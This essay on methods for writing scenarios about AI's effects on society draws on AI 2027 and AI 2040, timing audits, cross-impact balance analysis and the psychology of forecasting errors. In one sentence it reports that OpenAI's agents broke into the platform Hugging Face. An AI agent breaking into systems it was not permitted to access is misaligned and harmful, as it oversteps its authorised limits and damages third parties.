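The AI Futures Project considers retraining in a scenario where AI has automated all knowledge work, so office workers move into manual jobs or jobs in which customers want a human. The writer then has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do the manual ones. The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal. That follows if AI learns the new jobs within a few years, but a claims handler who retrains as a nurse in 2028 could still have a decade of work if robots take longer. The disagreement is then about how fast robotics will advance, which is easier to investigate than whether retraining works.

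Modest policies can do badly on the same test because they may leave the ending of a story unchanged. For these, the authors suggest looking for a scenario in which the policy would matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change their default story to reach it.

The draft that became *AI 2040* was meant to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had a superhuman programmer. But neither country would trust the other, and much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. A summary that merely recommended "a verified pause" could easily have hidden this inconsistency. *AI 2040* therefore adds an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Because of this change, it also recommends working on verification now in the real world.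 Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready.

One reader objected under the post that the equilibrium test is useless for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to come from ego or whim. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television over AI, American policy would shift a lot even though the country's interests had hardly changed. Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, wrote that politicians "follow a different rationality". This reader thought China was clearly America's main foreign policy challenge, yet Washington had just started a war with Iran and intervened in Venezuela.

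Writers can partly answer this objection by attributing incentives to individuals instead of countries. A president may care about votes, revenge or a place in history. But if every whim counts as an interest, any behaviour passes the test. The test therefore works best for organisations with many members and stable interests, such as insurers, unions and exam boards. For a single powerful person, past behaviour is a better guide, and rolling dice may be better than either.

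### Writing backward from a chosen future

Writers can also start with the world they want and work back to the present, which planners call backcasting. Suppose a country wants every class in 2040 to have 12 pupils instead of 24, so that children who learn facts from AI tutors get more attention from adults. It will need about twice as many teachers. If training and hiring them takes ten years, expansion has to begin by 2030, parliament has to approve the funding in 2029, and some party has to campaign on the idea in 2028. Working backward gives deadlines and a first step, which scenarios written forward from the present often lack.

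A plan can depend on a step without showing that anyone would take it. In 2028, for example, a finance minister can buy AI tutoring for a small fraction of a teacher's salary, and voters may prefer a tax cut. The writer has to go through the story again from the beginning and check at each date whether the people involved would do what the plan needs.

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, held a worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to describe a hopeful 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and the world had avoided major wars and other global catastrophes. They also had to write a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with events and a figure for each year, and short stories about ordinary days in that world. The yearly entries made it harder to jump from a troubled present to a pleasant future, and the stories drew attention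 to how people would live. But the rules excluded every future that went badly, so the submissions can't be used to estimate how likely a good 2045 was.

Kokotajlo and colleagues found how hard it can be to write towards a chosen outcome when they wrote the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project explains in its *Footnotes* that this ending was harder to write than the race ending because the team wanted a good outcome from a bad starting position. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to write a version that would work even if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find believable international politics to go with it. The failed attempt was useful because it suggested that by late 2027 in the story it was already too late for a safer plan.

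### *AI 2040*: a recommended future

*AI 2040* combines the two directions. It runs forward from the present but assumes an American government that takes its authors' advice. In the story, Congress passes a weak transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China. Most AI chips go into data centres that both countries can inspect. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause AI development when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and they use that AI to work on safety. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story's date for superintelligence without a deal, 2030, was the median estimate of Larsen, who led the project.

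The destination also limits how long the plan can take. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives three reasons to finish within a decade or two. First, treaties break down. The main nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, China might hide 1.5% of its computing power and, after somewhat more than ten years, use it to build a dangerous AI. Third, chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually anyone with a few hidden supercomputers could do the same. These reasons support a date around 2040 but not that exact year. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows so soon after the 2040 handover of some government powers to AI only for "narrative flow", and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AIs advised it.

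Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview with Kokotajlo on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours by citing some of the figures in *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo was much vaguer about how people would live without jobs. He expected today's political factions to break up and new ones to form around different issues. He also thought society would change more slowly than the economy, because people would still think at ordinary speed even if their AI advisers thought a hundred times faster. A writer who cares mainly about social effects could start from the 8% figure and fill in the years that *AI 2040* describes in little detail.

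Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, slightly higher than the range Timewell reported. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare in August 2026, said Kokotajlo's figure had risen from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo saw about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan went ahead. His figures give about a 15% chance (0.18 × 0.85) that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

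Kokotajlo also said it may have been a mistake that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He came to think that serious American regulation would realistically come first and make a deal easier. Writers building toward a big event can easily neglect the years before it. Others can try to do better, since the authors published a list of their assumptions, and *Additional research for Plan A* invites people to write scenarios that change any of them.

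### A sample entry

Here is an invented first draft of an entry about schools:

> **2029.** AI transforms education. Schools struggle to keep up, many teachers fear for their jobs, and the gap between rich and poor pupils grows.

Nobody makes a decision in this entry, and the entry would be hard to prove wrong in almost any year. The writer can improve it by choosing a place, listing the people with power over its schools and asking what each of them wants. Ohio is a suitable example because its school districts depend heavily on local property tax votes.

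> **2029.** Ohio's income tax receipts fall for a second year because companies are hiring fewer graduates. In March the legislature allows schools to count up to ten hours of AI tutoring a week as teaching time. Districts that can't find maths teachers sign up first, and by September 90 of about 600 districts are taking part. The largest teachers' union threatens to sue, then settles for a promise of no layoffs before 2032. Wealthy suburbs vote for higher property taxes to keep human teachers in every lesson. By December, Ohio has 3% fewer public school teachers than a year earlier, mostly because districts leave vacancies unfilled.

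The second version is longer, but each sentence gives a reader something to dispute. A union official might say that no union would accept a promise that runs out after three years. A tax expert might doubt that weak graduate hiring could reduce receipts so quickly. The second version also gives a cause for the gap between rich and poor, which is that wealthy suburbs can afford to vote for more teachers.

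The last sentence is close to a forecast, but people could still argue about how to count part-time staff and which months to compare. A checkable version would be "Ohio's official figures for autumn 2029 will show at least 3% fewer full-time-equivalent public school teachers than those for autumn 2028." In a note, the writer could give this a probability, say 15%. The writer could also explain there that 90 districts is a guess and the story would still work if the number were 40, but that the 2030 entry depends on the legislature changing the law.

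### Common failures

The dates in a finished story are hard to move. The *AI 2027* team's timing forecasts were ready only late in the work. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the main events to 2028 or 2029, or doubling or halving the speed of AI progress, would have been "a pretty large amount of work", so the team made few changes. The figures for computing power were much easier to adjust.

If everything in *AI 2027* happened a year later, the committee would vote on Agent-4 just before the presidential election of November 2028, and the politicians in the story would have different reasons to act. A writer can reduce the problems caused by moving dates by settling the main ones before writing any scenes, and by recording other events at first as "six months after the law passes" instead of "September 2029". Elections, school years and children's ages are tied to the calendar, so somebody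 still has to reread every entry after a move.

Writers can also become too sure of a story because they know it so well. People judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project lists this as a drawback of its own method and recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures. Writing a rough second story from a different starting point also helps. It need not take long, since the group thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none.

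Many stories also have too few shocks. A shock with a 3% chance of happening each month, to use Lifland's example, has about an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years (1 − 0.97⁶⁰). Lifland thought that *AI 2027* should perhaps have had more shocks, but understood that writers hold back because critics can mock any particular one as far-fetched. The Ohio story could include a cyberattack that shuts down AI tutoring for three weeks in 2030, with a note that a court ruling or a scandal over pupils' data would have served equally well.

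## Checking that events and dates fit together

The events in a scenario can be plausible but too close together. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases the cheap version of Agent-3 in July 2027, and that same month people are playing polished video games that took a month to make. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a reader's list of objections, points out that these games could not have appeared before August. The plot doesn't depend on this, but the same kind of mistake can lead a scenario to place mass unemployment several years too early.

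A story has *timing consistency* if it leaves enough time before each event for everything that event depends on to happen. A writer can check this with pencil and paper.

### The timing audit

Suppose the insurance city's story says that at the start of 2032 national statistics show a large fall in the number of claims handlers. The writer lists the events that have to come first, what each one depends on, and the shortest and longest plausible *lag*, meaning the time between a cause and its effect. An event's earliest date is the earliest date of whatever it depends on plus the shortest lag. Its latest date is the latest date of whatever it depends on plus the longest lag. With invented lags, and counting from the start of each year, the audit looks like this:

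| Event | Depends on | Lag | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can settle an ordinary claim alone | (starting point) | | 2028 | 2028 |
| Insurers can buy approved products that do it | The ability | 1 to 3 years | 2029 | 2031 |
| Insurers have reorganised around the products | Approved products | 2 to 5 years | 2031 | 2036 |
| Job losses show in national statistics | Reorganised insurers | 1 to 2 years | 2032 | 2038 |

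The story's date of 2032 is possible only if every step goes as fast as it plausibly can. If each of the three steps had a one in five chance of going that fast, and the steps were independent, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. They probably aren't independent, because a government keen on AI might hurry the approvals and also make it easier to dismiss people. The writer can put such a government into the story and keep 2032, or move the job losses to around 2035.

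When an event needs several things to happen first, the writer works out a date from each requirement and takes the latest. For example, if the insurers have promised their union that nobody will lose a job before 2033, the losses can't show in the statistics before 2034, however quickly the regulators act. When any one of several causes would be enough, the writer takes the earliest date.

The audit also shows which facts are worth looking up. Reorganisation accounts for three of the six years between 2032 and 2038, so the writer should ask a few insurers how long their last big change of computer system took. The writer should also check the starting point, because if the ability comes in 2030, every later date moves back by two years.

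### Overlapping steps and faster AI

Real companies don't wait politely for one step to end before they begin the next. An insurer might start reorganising a year before approval, while it is still testing the product, and the first job losses might come halfway through the reorganisation. AI could also shorten some of the lags by writing the software, preparing the paperwork for regulators and retraining staff. The effect on the dates depends on which steps change:

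| Assumption | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Each step waits for the one before | 2032 | 2038 |
| Insurers start reorganising a year before approval | 2031 | 2037 |
| They start a year early, and jobs go halfway through | 2030 | Mid-2034 |
| No overlap, but AI halves the time to approved products | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 |
| No overlap, but AI halves that time and the reorganisation | Mid-2030 | 2034 |

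A story that gives 2032 as the date falls at the edge of the range in the first row and well inside the range in the last. So a writer who believes in early job losses should explain the overlap or the faster reorganisation rather than just say that AI is very capable. Notice periods, office leases and the time between elections stay the same however capable AI is, unless somebody changes the law or the contract.

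Steps can also fail and have to be repeated. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a forum post about automation, mentions several well-known companies that dismissed their call-centre workers and rehired them soon after. If the insurers have to repeat their reorganisation, which takes at least two years, the earliest date in the first row moves from 2032 to 2034.

### How long real changes have taken

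Individuals can take up AI very quickly, since anyone can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the summer of 2025, 46% of American adults in one survey were using language models at work, according to other researchers cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). That figure doesn't measure how much of their work these users hand over to AI.

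The best evidence on companies concerns whom they employ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to other work, after the researchers allowed for shocks to particular firms, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces labour instead of assisting it. If AI is the cause, young workers' employment fell within three years of the product's release, a year less than the fastest route in the insurance example.

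Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects on the labour market may be appearing as slower hiring and not as higher unemployment. One likely reason is that a company can stop recruiting without reorganising anything. A storyline should therefore treat "insurers stop hiring trainees" and "insurers dismiss claims handlers" as separate events with different lags. It should also name the statistic it uses, because a fall in young people's employment can be obvious in payroll data while total employment in the same occupations has hardly changed.

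Call centres show how slowly a whole workforce can shrink, even when the financial incentive to replace workers is strong. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human and at pennies with an AI. In October 2026, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, put worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began within about two years of ChatGPT's release, but it has averaged only about 2% a year since the peak. At that pace, employment would not be a quarter below its peak until about 2036.

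The forum post's short answer was that automation hadn't happened yet because the technology wasn't good enough. If so, slow customers and managers may not be the main cause of the delay, and the lag between AI being able to do the whole job and people losing jobs has hardly begun. That lag could turn out to be much shorter than the time since 2022 suggests. A writer should measure it from when AI can do the whole job, not from when the first impressive product comes out. AI could even create work for some call centres. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an early AI translation feature raised eBay's international exports by 17.5%. It also cites the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks AI may now be making labour easier to trade across borders in a similar way.

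Schools have reacted to AI within weeks but have taken years to settle on a policy. According to Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026), Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it in January 2023. By May, New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" it. In March 2026 the city proposed guidelines that left most decisions to individual teachers, then paused them after intense protests. On 2 September it banned AI for pupils up to eighth grade, about 600,000 children according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Later that day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for its roughly 378,000 students. Both districts now have a year to write longer-term policies, which would come nearly five years after ChatGPT's release.

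A ban also takes time to work, and may never take full effect. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says schools can hardly turn generative AI off, because it is now part of search engines, translation tools and presentation software. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but they can't avoid seeing them. "Los Angeles bans AI" and "students in Los Angeles stop using AI" are separate events, and a writer shouldn't give them the same date.

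This record helps check the invented Ohio entry for 2029, in which the legislature allows AI tutoring in March and 90 districts take part by September. Six months is quick but believable, since New York and Los Angeles both changed direction within months. The entry's weakness is that no parents object. The groups that campaigned against classroom AI in 2026 would probably still exist three years later, and they could delay or reverse the law.

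Atomic weapons had longer lags, even in wartime. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, recount that the physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Two German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used one three weeks later. The last step was short because the government that paid for the weapon was also its only user. A product that thousands of firms must buy, test and fit into their work doesn't have that advantage.

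| Change | Time it took |
|---|---|
| First school bans on ChatGPT | 1 to 2 months from its release |
| New York's change from ban to welcome | 4 months |
| First annual fall in call-centre employment | About 2 years from ChatGPT's release |
| 46% of surveyed American adults using language models at work | About 2½ years |
| Clear fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs | Under 3 years |
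| Long-term AI policies in New York and Los Angeles schools | At least 4 years so far for both |
| From the discovery of fission to a bomb | 6½ years |

Individual use, bans and hiring freezes have short lags, while cutting an existing workforce and agreeing on lasting rules take much longer. In the insurance example, the two to five years allowed for reorganisation looks too long for ending trainee hiring but could be too short for losing half of all claims handlers.

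*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* questions the speed of two social events in *AI 2027*. It doubts that one American in ten could come to see an AI as a close friend so soon after the July 2027 release. But people have been talking to chatbots since 2022, so the habit would have had almost five years to spread, not one month. The critic had also never seen the White House spot a problem, gather ten people and hold a committee vote within a month, as it does in the scenario's October 2027. That is fast for a formal body, but a president could privately consult nine people in a week. Small groups can decide things quickly, as when the Los Angeles moratorium surprised even school district officials.

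### Cross-impact balance

The audit follows one chain of causes at a time, but social changes also act on each other. Weak hiring may put students off university, for example, and a shortage of graduates may then push employers to automate more. *Cross-impact balance analysis* checks whether several such changes can exist together. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed it in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets.

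The analyst chooses the factors that matter and gives each one a few possible states. For every pair of factors, experts judge how much each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The invented matrix below has three factors: how many graduates offices hire, how many students enrol in courses that lead to office jobs, and whether voters are calm or angry about AI. The rows are causes and the columns are effects.

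| | Hiring strong | Hiring weak | Enrolment high | Enrolment low | Voters calm | Voters angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring strong** | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Hiring weak** | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Enrolment high** | +2 | −2 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Enrolment low** | −2 | +2 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Voters calm** | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **Voters angry** | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | | |

Each number needs a reason. High enrolment scores +1 for angry voters because more graduates will compete for the same jobs. Angry voters score +1 for strong hiring because politicians may pay firms to keep junior posts.

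To test a combination, the analyst takes the rows for its three states and adds up each column. The combination is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total. Take weak hiring, low enrolment and angry voters:

- Weak hiring gets +2 from low enrolment and −1 from angry voters, a total of +1. Strong hiring gets −1.
- Low enrolment gets +2 from weak hiring. High enrolment gets −2.
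- Angry voters get +2 from weak hiring and −1 from low enrolment, a total of +1. Calm voters get −1.

All three factors are in the state with the higher total, so the combination is consistent. Weak hiring, high enrolment and calm voters form an inconsistent combination, because each state has a lower total than its alternative. High enrolment scores −2 against +2 for low enrolment, and calm voters score −3 against +3 for angry ones. Weak hiring scores −1 against +1 for the alternative, because nothing in the matrix supports it.

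In an AI scenario, the analyst can add AI's effect on hiring as a constant outside push of +3 for weak hiring and −3 for strong hiring. In the combination of weak hiring, high enrolment and calm voters, weak hiring then passes, but the other two still fail. Without the push, two of the eight possible combinations are consistent: strong hiring with high enrolment and calm voters, and weak hiring with low enrolment and angry voters. With the push, only the second is consistent. A writer who accepts these scores and has AI wipe out graduate hiring therefore can't keep enrolment high and voters calm.

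*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) gives a larger example of five people who influence each other's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other. Intuition easily misses indirect effects like this. Even a modest scenario with ten factors has 90 possible influences, of which about half usually matter, and about 59,000 combinations if each factor has three states (Weimer-Jehle, *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, 2023). Psychology experiments suggest that people can reliably keep track of only about seven interacting things at once.

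The basic method has no dates, but it can suggest an order of events. When a combination is inconsistent, the analyst can change one factor at a time to the state with the highest total, starting with the factor that reacts fastest. Suppose AI has just weakened hiring while enrolment is still high and voters are calm. If opinion moves faster than enrolment, voters become angry first and enrolment falls later. *Enhancing Scenario Technique by Time-Variant Impacts* proposes letting the scores change over time as well. In the example, weak hiring could have no effect on enrolment in the first year, while applicants still rely on old information, and have its full effect after that.

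A story that moves through time will therefore pass through some inconsistent years. These need not be mistakes, as long as the writer knows which pressures are building up and how long they can last. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, measures how far each period in a sequence is from a consistent state, but warns that the result is still "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and not a tested model of how society changes. *Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) notes that the scores are only rankings, although the method adds them up like measurements. Nobody has shown that two influences of +1 equal one of +2, so the writer should change the doubtful scores by a point or two and see whether the same combinations stay consistent. In the invented matrix, if angry voters scored +3 for strong hiring and −3 for weak hiring, instead of +1 and −1, the combination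 of weak hiring, low enrolment and angry voters would no longer be consistent without the push from AI.

### Consistency and traceability

Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, separates four levels of consistency. A scenario is internally consistent if its elements don't contradict one another. A set is consistent if all its scenarios treat cause and effect in the same way, so that weak hiring doesn't anger voters in one and calm them in another without a reason. Different forms of the same scenario, such as the text of *AI 2027* and the charts beside it, should also agree. Finally, the models behind those forms should agree. They wouldn't if an economist's spreadsheet assumed that dismissed workers find new jobs within a year while the story had them protesting for five.

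Kosow treats consistency as a substitute for checking against facts, which is impossible for events that haven't happened. Consistency protects against arbitrary stories, but it isn't enough to make a story plausible. For example, a scenario in which every insurer dismisses its whole staff in one day could be consistent but still implausible.

*Traceability* means that people can follow how a scenario came about. Kosow wants readers to be able to see which future developments the writers considered, how they thought those developments affect one another, why they combined them into this story, and why they chose this set of stories rather than a larger or different one. A timing audit helps show how the writers thought developments affect one another, because it puts every lag in a table where readers can dispute it.

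Kosow applied these definitions to two projects that combined cross-impact balance with computer models, one on Germany's environment in 2030 and one on Lima's water supply in 2040, and interviewed 32 people. The interviewees could easily follow the assumptions about future developments, but those who had not done the cross-impact work found it much harder to see how the developments affected each other or why the team had combined them as it did. The Lima team also knowingly gave up consistency in one of its four scenarios to keep the support of the group that had worked on them. Each important score in a matrix therefore needs a sentence of explanation beside it, and the final text needs another consistency check after everyone has edited it.

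### Leaving society unchanged

Many AI scenarios put the technology of ten years from now into today's society. Virmajoki and Laakkonen use atomic weapons to show why this goes wrong. They ask what would have happened if countries had been able to build the bomb in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression and the rise of Hitler, instead of in 1945. Germany might have had it while rearming, and Japan while expanding in Asia. The same weapon would have led to a very different history over the following decades. Someone in the 1930s trying to foresee the bomb's effects therefore had to think about the coming war as well as the technology.

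Virmajoki and Laakkonen recommend writing one set of scenarios about AI and another about the society it will enter, and only then combining them. Their example is software that finds links between distant fields of research. It could speed up collaboration in a university that rewards work across departments, but even excellent software would change little where departments keep to themselves. This is a thought experiment, not a test of the method. The comparison with the atomic bomb is also imperfect, because a few governments controlled the bomb, whereas millions of people decide for themselves whether to use AI. But the effects of both technologies depend on the society they enter.

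For a dated story, this means checking what else will have changed by the time of each AI event. If AI tutors become better than most teachers in 2032, many parents of that year's new pupils will have used chatbots for their own homework. Voters will have been through the 2028 presidential election, and teachers may have negotiated contracts that mention AI. Earlier AI will have caused some of these changes, so the writer can't add them as background at the end.

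The opposite mistake is to have a whole society suddenly change its mind. Max Harms, who found *AI 2027* too smooth, also distrusts sudden shifts like the one in its entry "China Wakes Up". He thinks that people rarely change their views suddenly without a big event, and that even the release of ChatGPT only convinced most people that AI was probably important. A writer who needs a sudden shift in opinion should include the event that causes it.

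### The planning fallacy

Even careful writers tend to make their lags too short. People usually estimate how long a project will take by imagining each step going to plan, so they finish late. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. Harms argued that the method behind *AI 2027*, repeatedly asking for the most plausible next step, makes the same error likely. Delays also tend to be larger than time savings, because a two-year step can't finish more than two years early, but a lawsuit or a war can easily make it five years late.

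Suppose a story has six steps in a row and each has a 20% chance of a two-year delay, independently of the others. A writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome leaves out every delay, just as such a writer leaves out wars and market crashes. But the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, so the final date is too early about three times out of four, and the average total delay is 2.4 years. (Using the median lag for every step doesn't solve the problem, because median lags don't generally add up to the median date.)

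Harms predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast. For 2025 they had some reason to, since progress on its numerical measures was slower than predicted. But critics can overcorrect. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* called a 50% speed-up of AI research in early 2026 plausible but too fast, because organisations are slow to change how they work. It would have put the June 2027 scene, in which most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer usefully contribute, decades later. By November 2026 the speed-up was months ahead of the story. An AI company that can start using the tools it builds the same day has few of the lags that slow an insurer or a school district.

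It is better to replace imagined lags with measured ones from similar cases than to add a few years to every date. A writer could use the time the same insurers took to move their claims online, or the time the same school district took to approve its last new curriculum. Where no similar case exists, the writer can put a specific delay into the story. After an AI wrongly rejects thousands of flood claims in the insurance city, for example, a court could suspend automated claims decisions for 18 months, starting in 2030. If an election or a budget in the story then has to be delayed by 18 months as well, the writer has found a connection between events that was missing from the first draft.

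## Estimating how likely a story is

A story comes true only if everything in it happens, so it can't be more probable than its least likely event. Suppose the insurance city's story has three events: regulators let AI settle claims (A), insurers stop hiring trainees (B), and the local college drops its insurance course (C). The probability of all three is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

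The last two factors are *conditional probabilities*, meaning the chance of an event given that others have happened. If A has a 70% chance, B has an 80% chance once A has happened, and C has a 50% chance once both have, the whole story has a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5).

The product shrinks quickly as a story gets longer:

| Probability of each event, given the earlier ones | 5 events | 15 events | 30 events |
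|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 4% |
| 80% | 33% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

*AI 2027* contains hundreds of events, so the chance that all of them happen as written is practically zero. This is not a criticism, because the same would be true of a history of the next five years written today, even if it turned out to be perfectly accurate. Gary Marcus wanted the scenario's readers to see some odds, but odds for the complete text would have been uninformative.

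The estimate also depends on how many steps someone splits the story into, though it shouldn't. If a reader gives a 73% chance that insurers will replace their trainees with AI, and then splits this into an approval, a purchase and a hiring freeze, the three conditional probabilities have to multiply to 73%, as they do if each is about 90%. But people tend to give every step 80 or 90%, whether there are three steps or fifteen, so a longer list produces a lower probability for the same story.

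Adding a new detail is different, because it really does make a story less likely. A reader might judge three versions of the invented Ohio entry, in which schools may count AI tutoring as teaching time, as follows:

| Version | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exactly 90 districts take part by September 2029 | Under 1% |
| Between 30 and 200 districts take part by September 2029 | 10% |
| Ohio allows it by the end of 2031, and some districts take part | 35% |

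The 35% is the useful figure, because it belongs to the broad claim on which the rest of the story depends.

### How detail sways people's estimates

Under the *conjunction rule*, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. People who judge by feel often break this rule, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told subjects about a fictional woman named Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. Most subjects thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller.

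In July 1982, the two psychologists also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

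Students made the same mistake about other events. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates in Canada to estimate the probability of disasters and other events in 1983. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% among students who were instead asked about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

Causal links seem to explain much of this. In another test, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. Scenarios are full of such links. "Parliament bans AI tutors after a company leaks pupils' records" may feel more likely than "Parliament bans AI tutors", although the second also covers bans that follow a teachers' strike, a lawsuit or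 a change of government.

One objection to the Linda problem is that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That can't explain the Istanbul result. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". But some forecasters in the first group may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. In that case their mistake was a lack of imagination, and 0.14% was the worse of the two estimates. The conjunction rule shows that the two figures can't both be right, but not which one is wrong.

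Researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, and the dispute is mostly about what it means. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews a 1996 exchange in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when questions are about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people made far fewer conjunction errors when asked how many people out of a given number fit each description. Collins sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but not with his wish to overturn the earlier findings. Both sides of the dispute suggest that someone judging a scenario does better to ask "Of 100 futures in which regulators approve the software, in how many do insurers stop hiring trainees?" than to ask how likely the hiring freeze feels. This may help less with scenarios than it did in the experiments,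 which were about groups of real people, because nobody can count futures.

### Unpacking and imagining

Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler later proposed *support theory* to explain why a fuller description raises people's estimates. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

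support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Listing the ways A could happen (called *unpacking*) usually increases its support, because it reminds people of things they had overlooked. Suppose "half of the city's claims handlers lose their jobs by 2035" has a support of 2 and "they don't" has a support of 3. The judged probability is 2/5, or 40%. Someone then unpacks the job losses into losses from AI, from moving the work abroad and from mergers, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Their total support is 3, so the judged probability rises to 3/6, or 50%, without any new information about the city.

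The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a large effect of this kind among experts. In exercises described in his 2005 book, political experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. According to Bryan Caplan's 2006 summary on the economics website Econlib, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercises. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada totaled 158%.

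LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review that shares its title with Tetlock's book, that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was stronger among experts than among well-informed amateurs. It was also stronger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, but they were also more likely to take a scenario exercise seriously and be misled by it. Adding detail strengthened the effect, which was also larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. This is a particular problem for scenarios about AI and society, since nearly all of them are about change.

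A simple correction is to scale the numbers down until they add up to 100%. If an expert gave an outcome 40% and the total was 158%, that outcome would become 25% (0.40 ÷ 1.58). But scaling shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so dramatic outcomes keep too large a share. A reader can reduce this problem by writing down a probability for the main outcome before reading the scenario, then looking for a specific reason behind any change. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's hedgehogs saw that their numbers were illogical, they tended to return to their estimates from before the exercise, while foxes moved toward the ones they had formed during it.

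Tetlock's evidence that scenario exercises make forecasts illogical is stronger than his evidence that they make forecasts less accurate. Probabilities adding up to 158% would have been wrong whatever happened in Canada. Caplan writes that the exercises also reduced accuracy, because people raised the probabilities of events that then didn't happen, but LeCompte calls the evidence for this limited. Neither gives a reason to think that all scenario work does harm. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, some participants in Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments received under an hour of training a year in developing scenarios, and others in probabilistic reasoning. The scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that about an hour of training had improved forecasts by roughly 10%,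 though he did not credit that gain to scenarios alone.

### The opposite error

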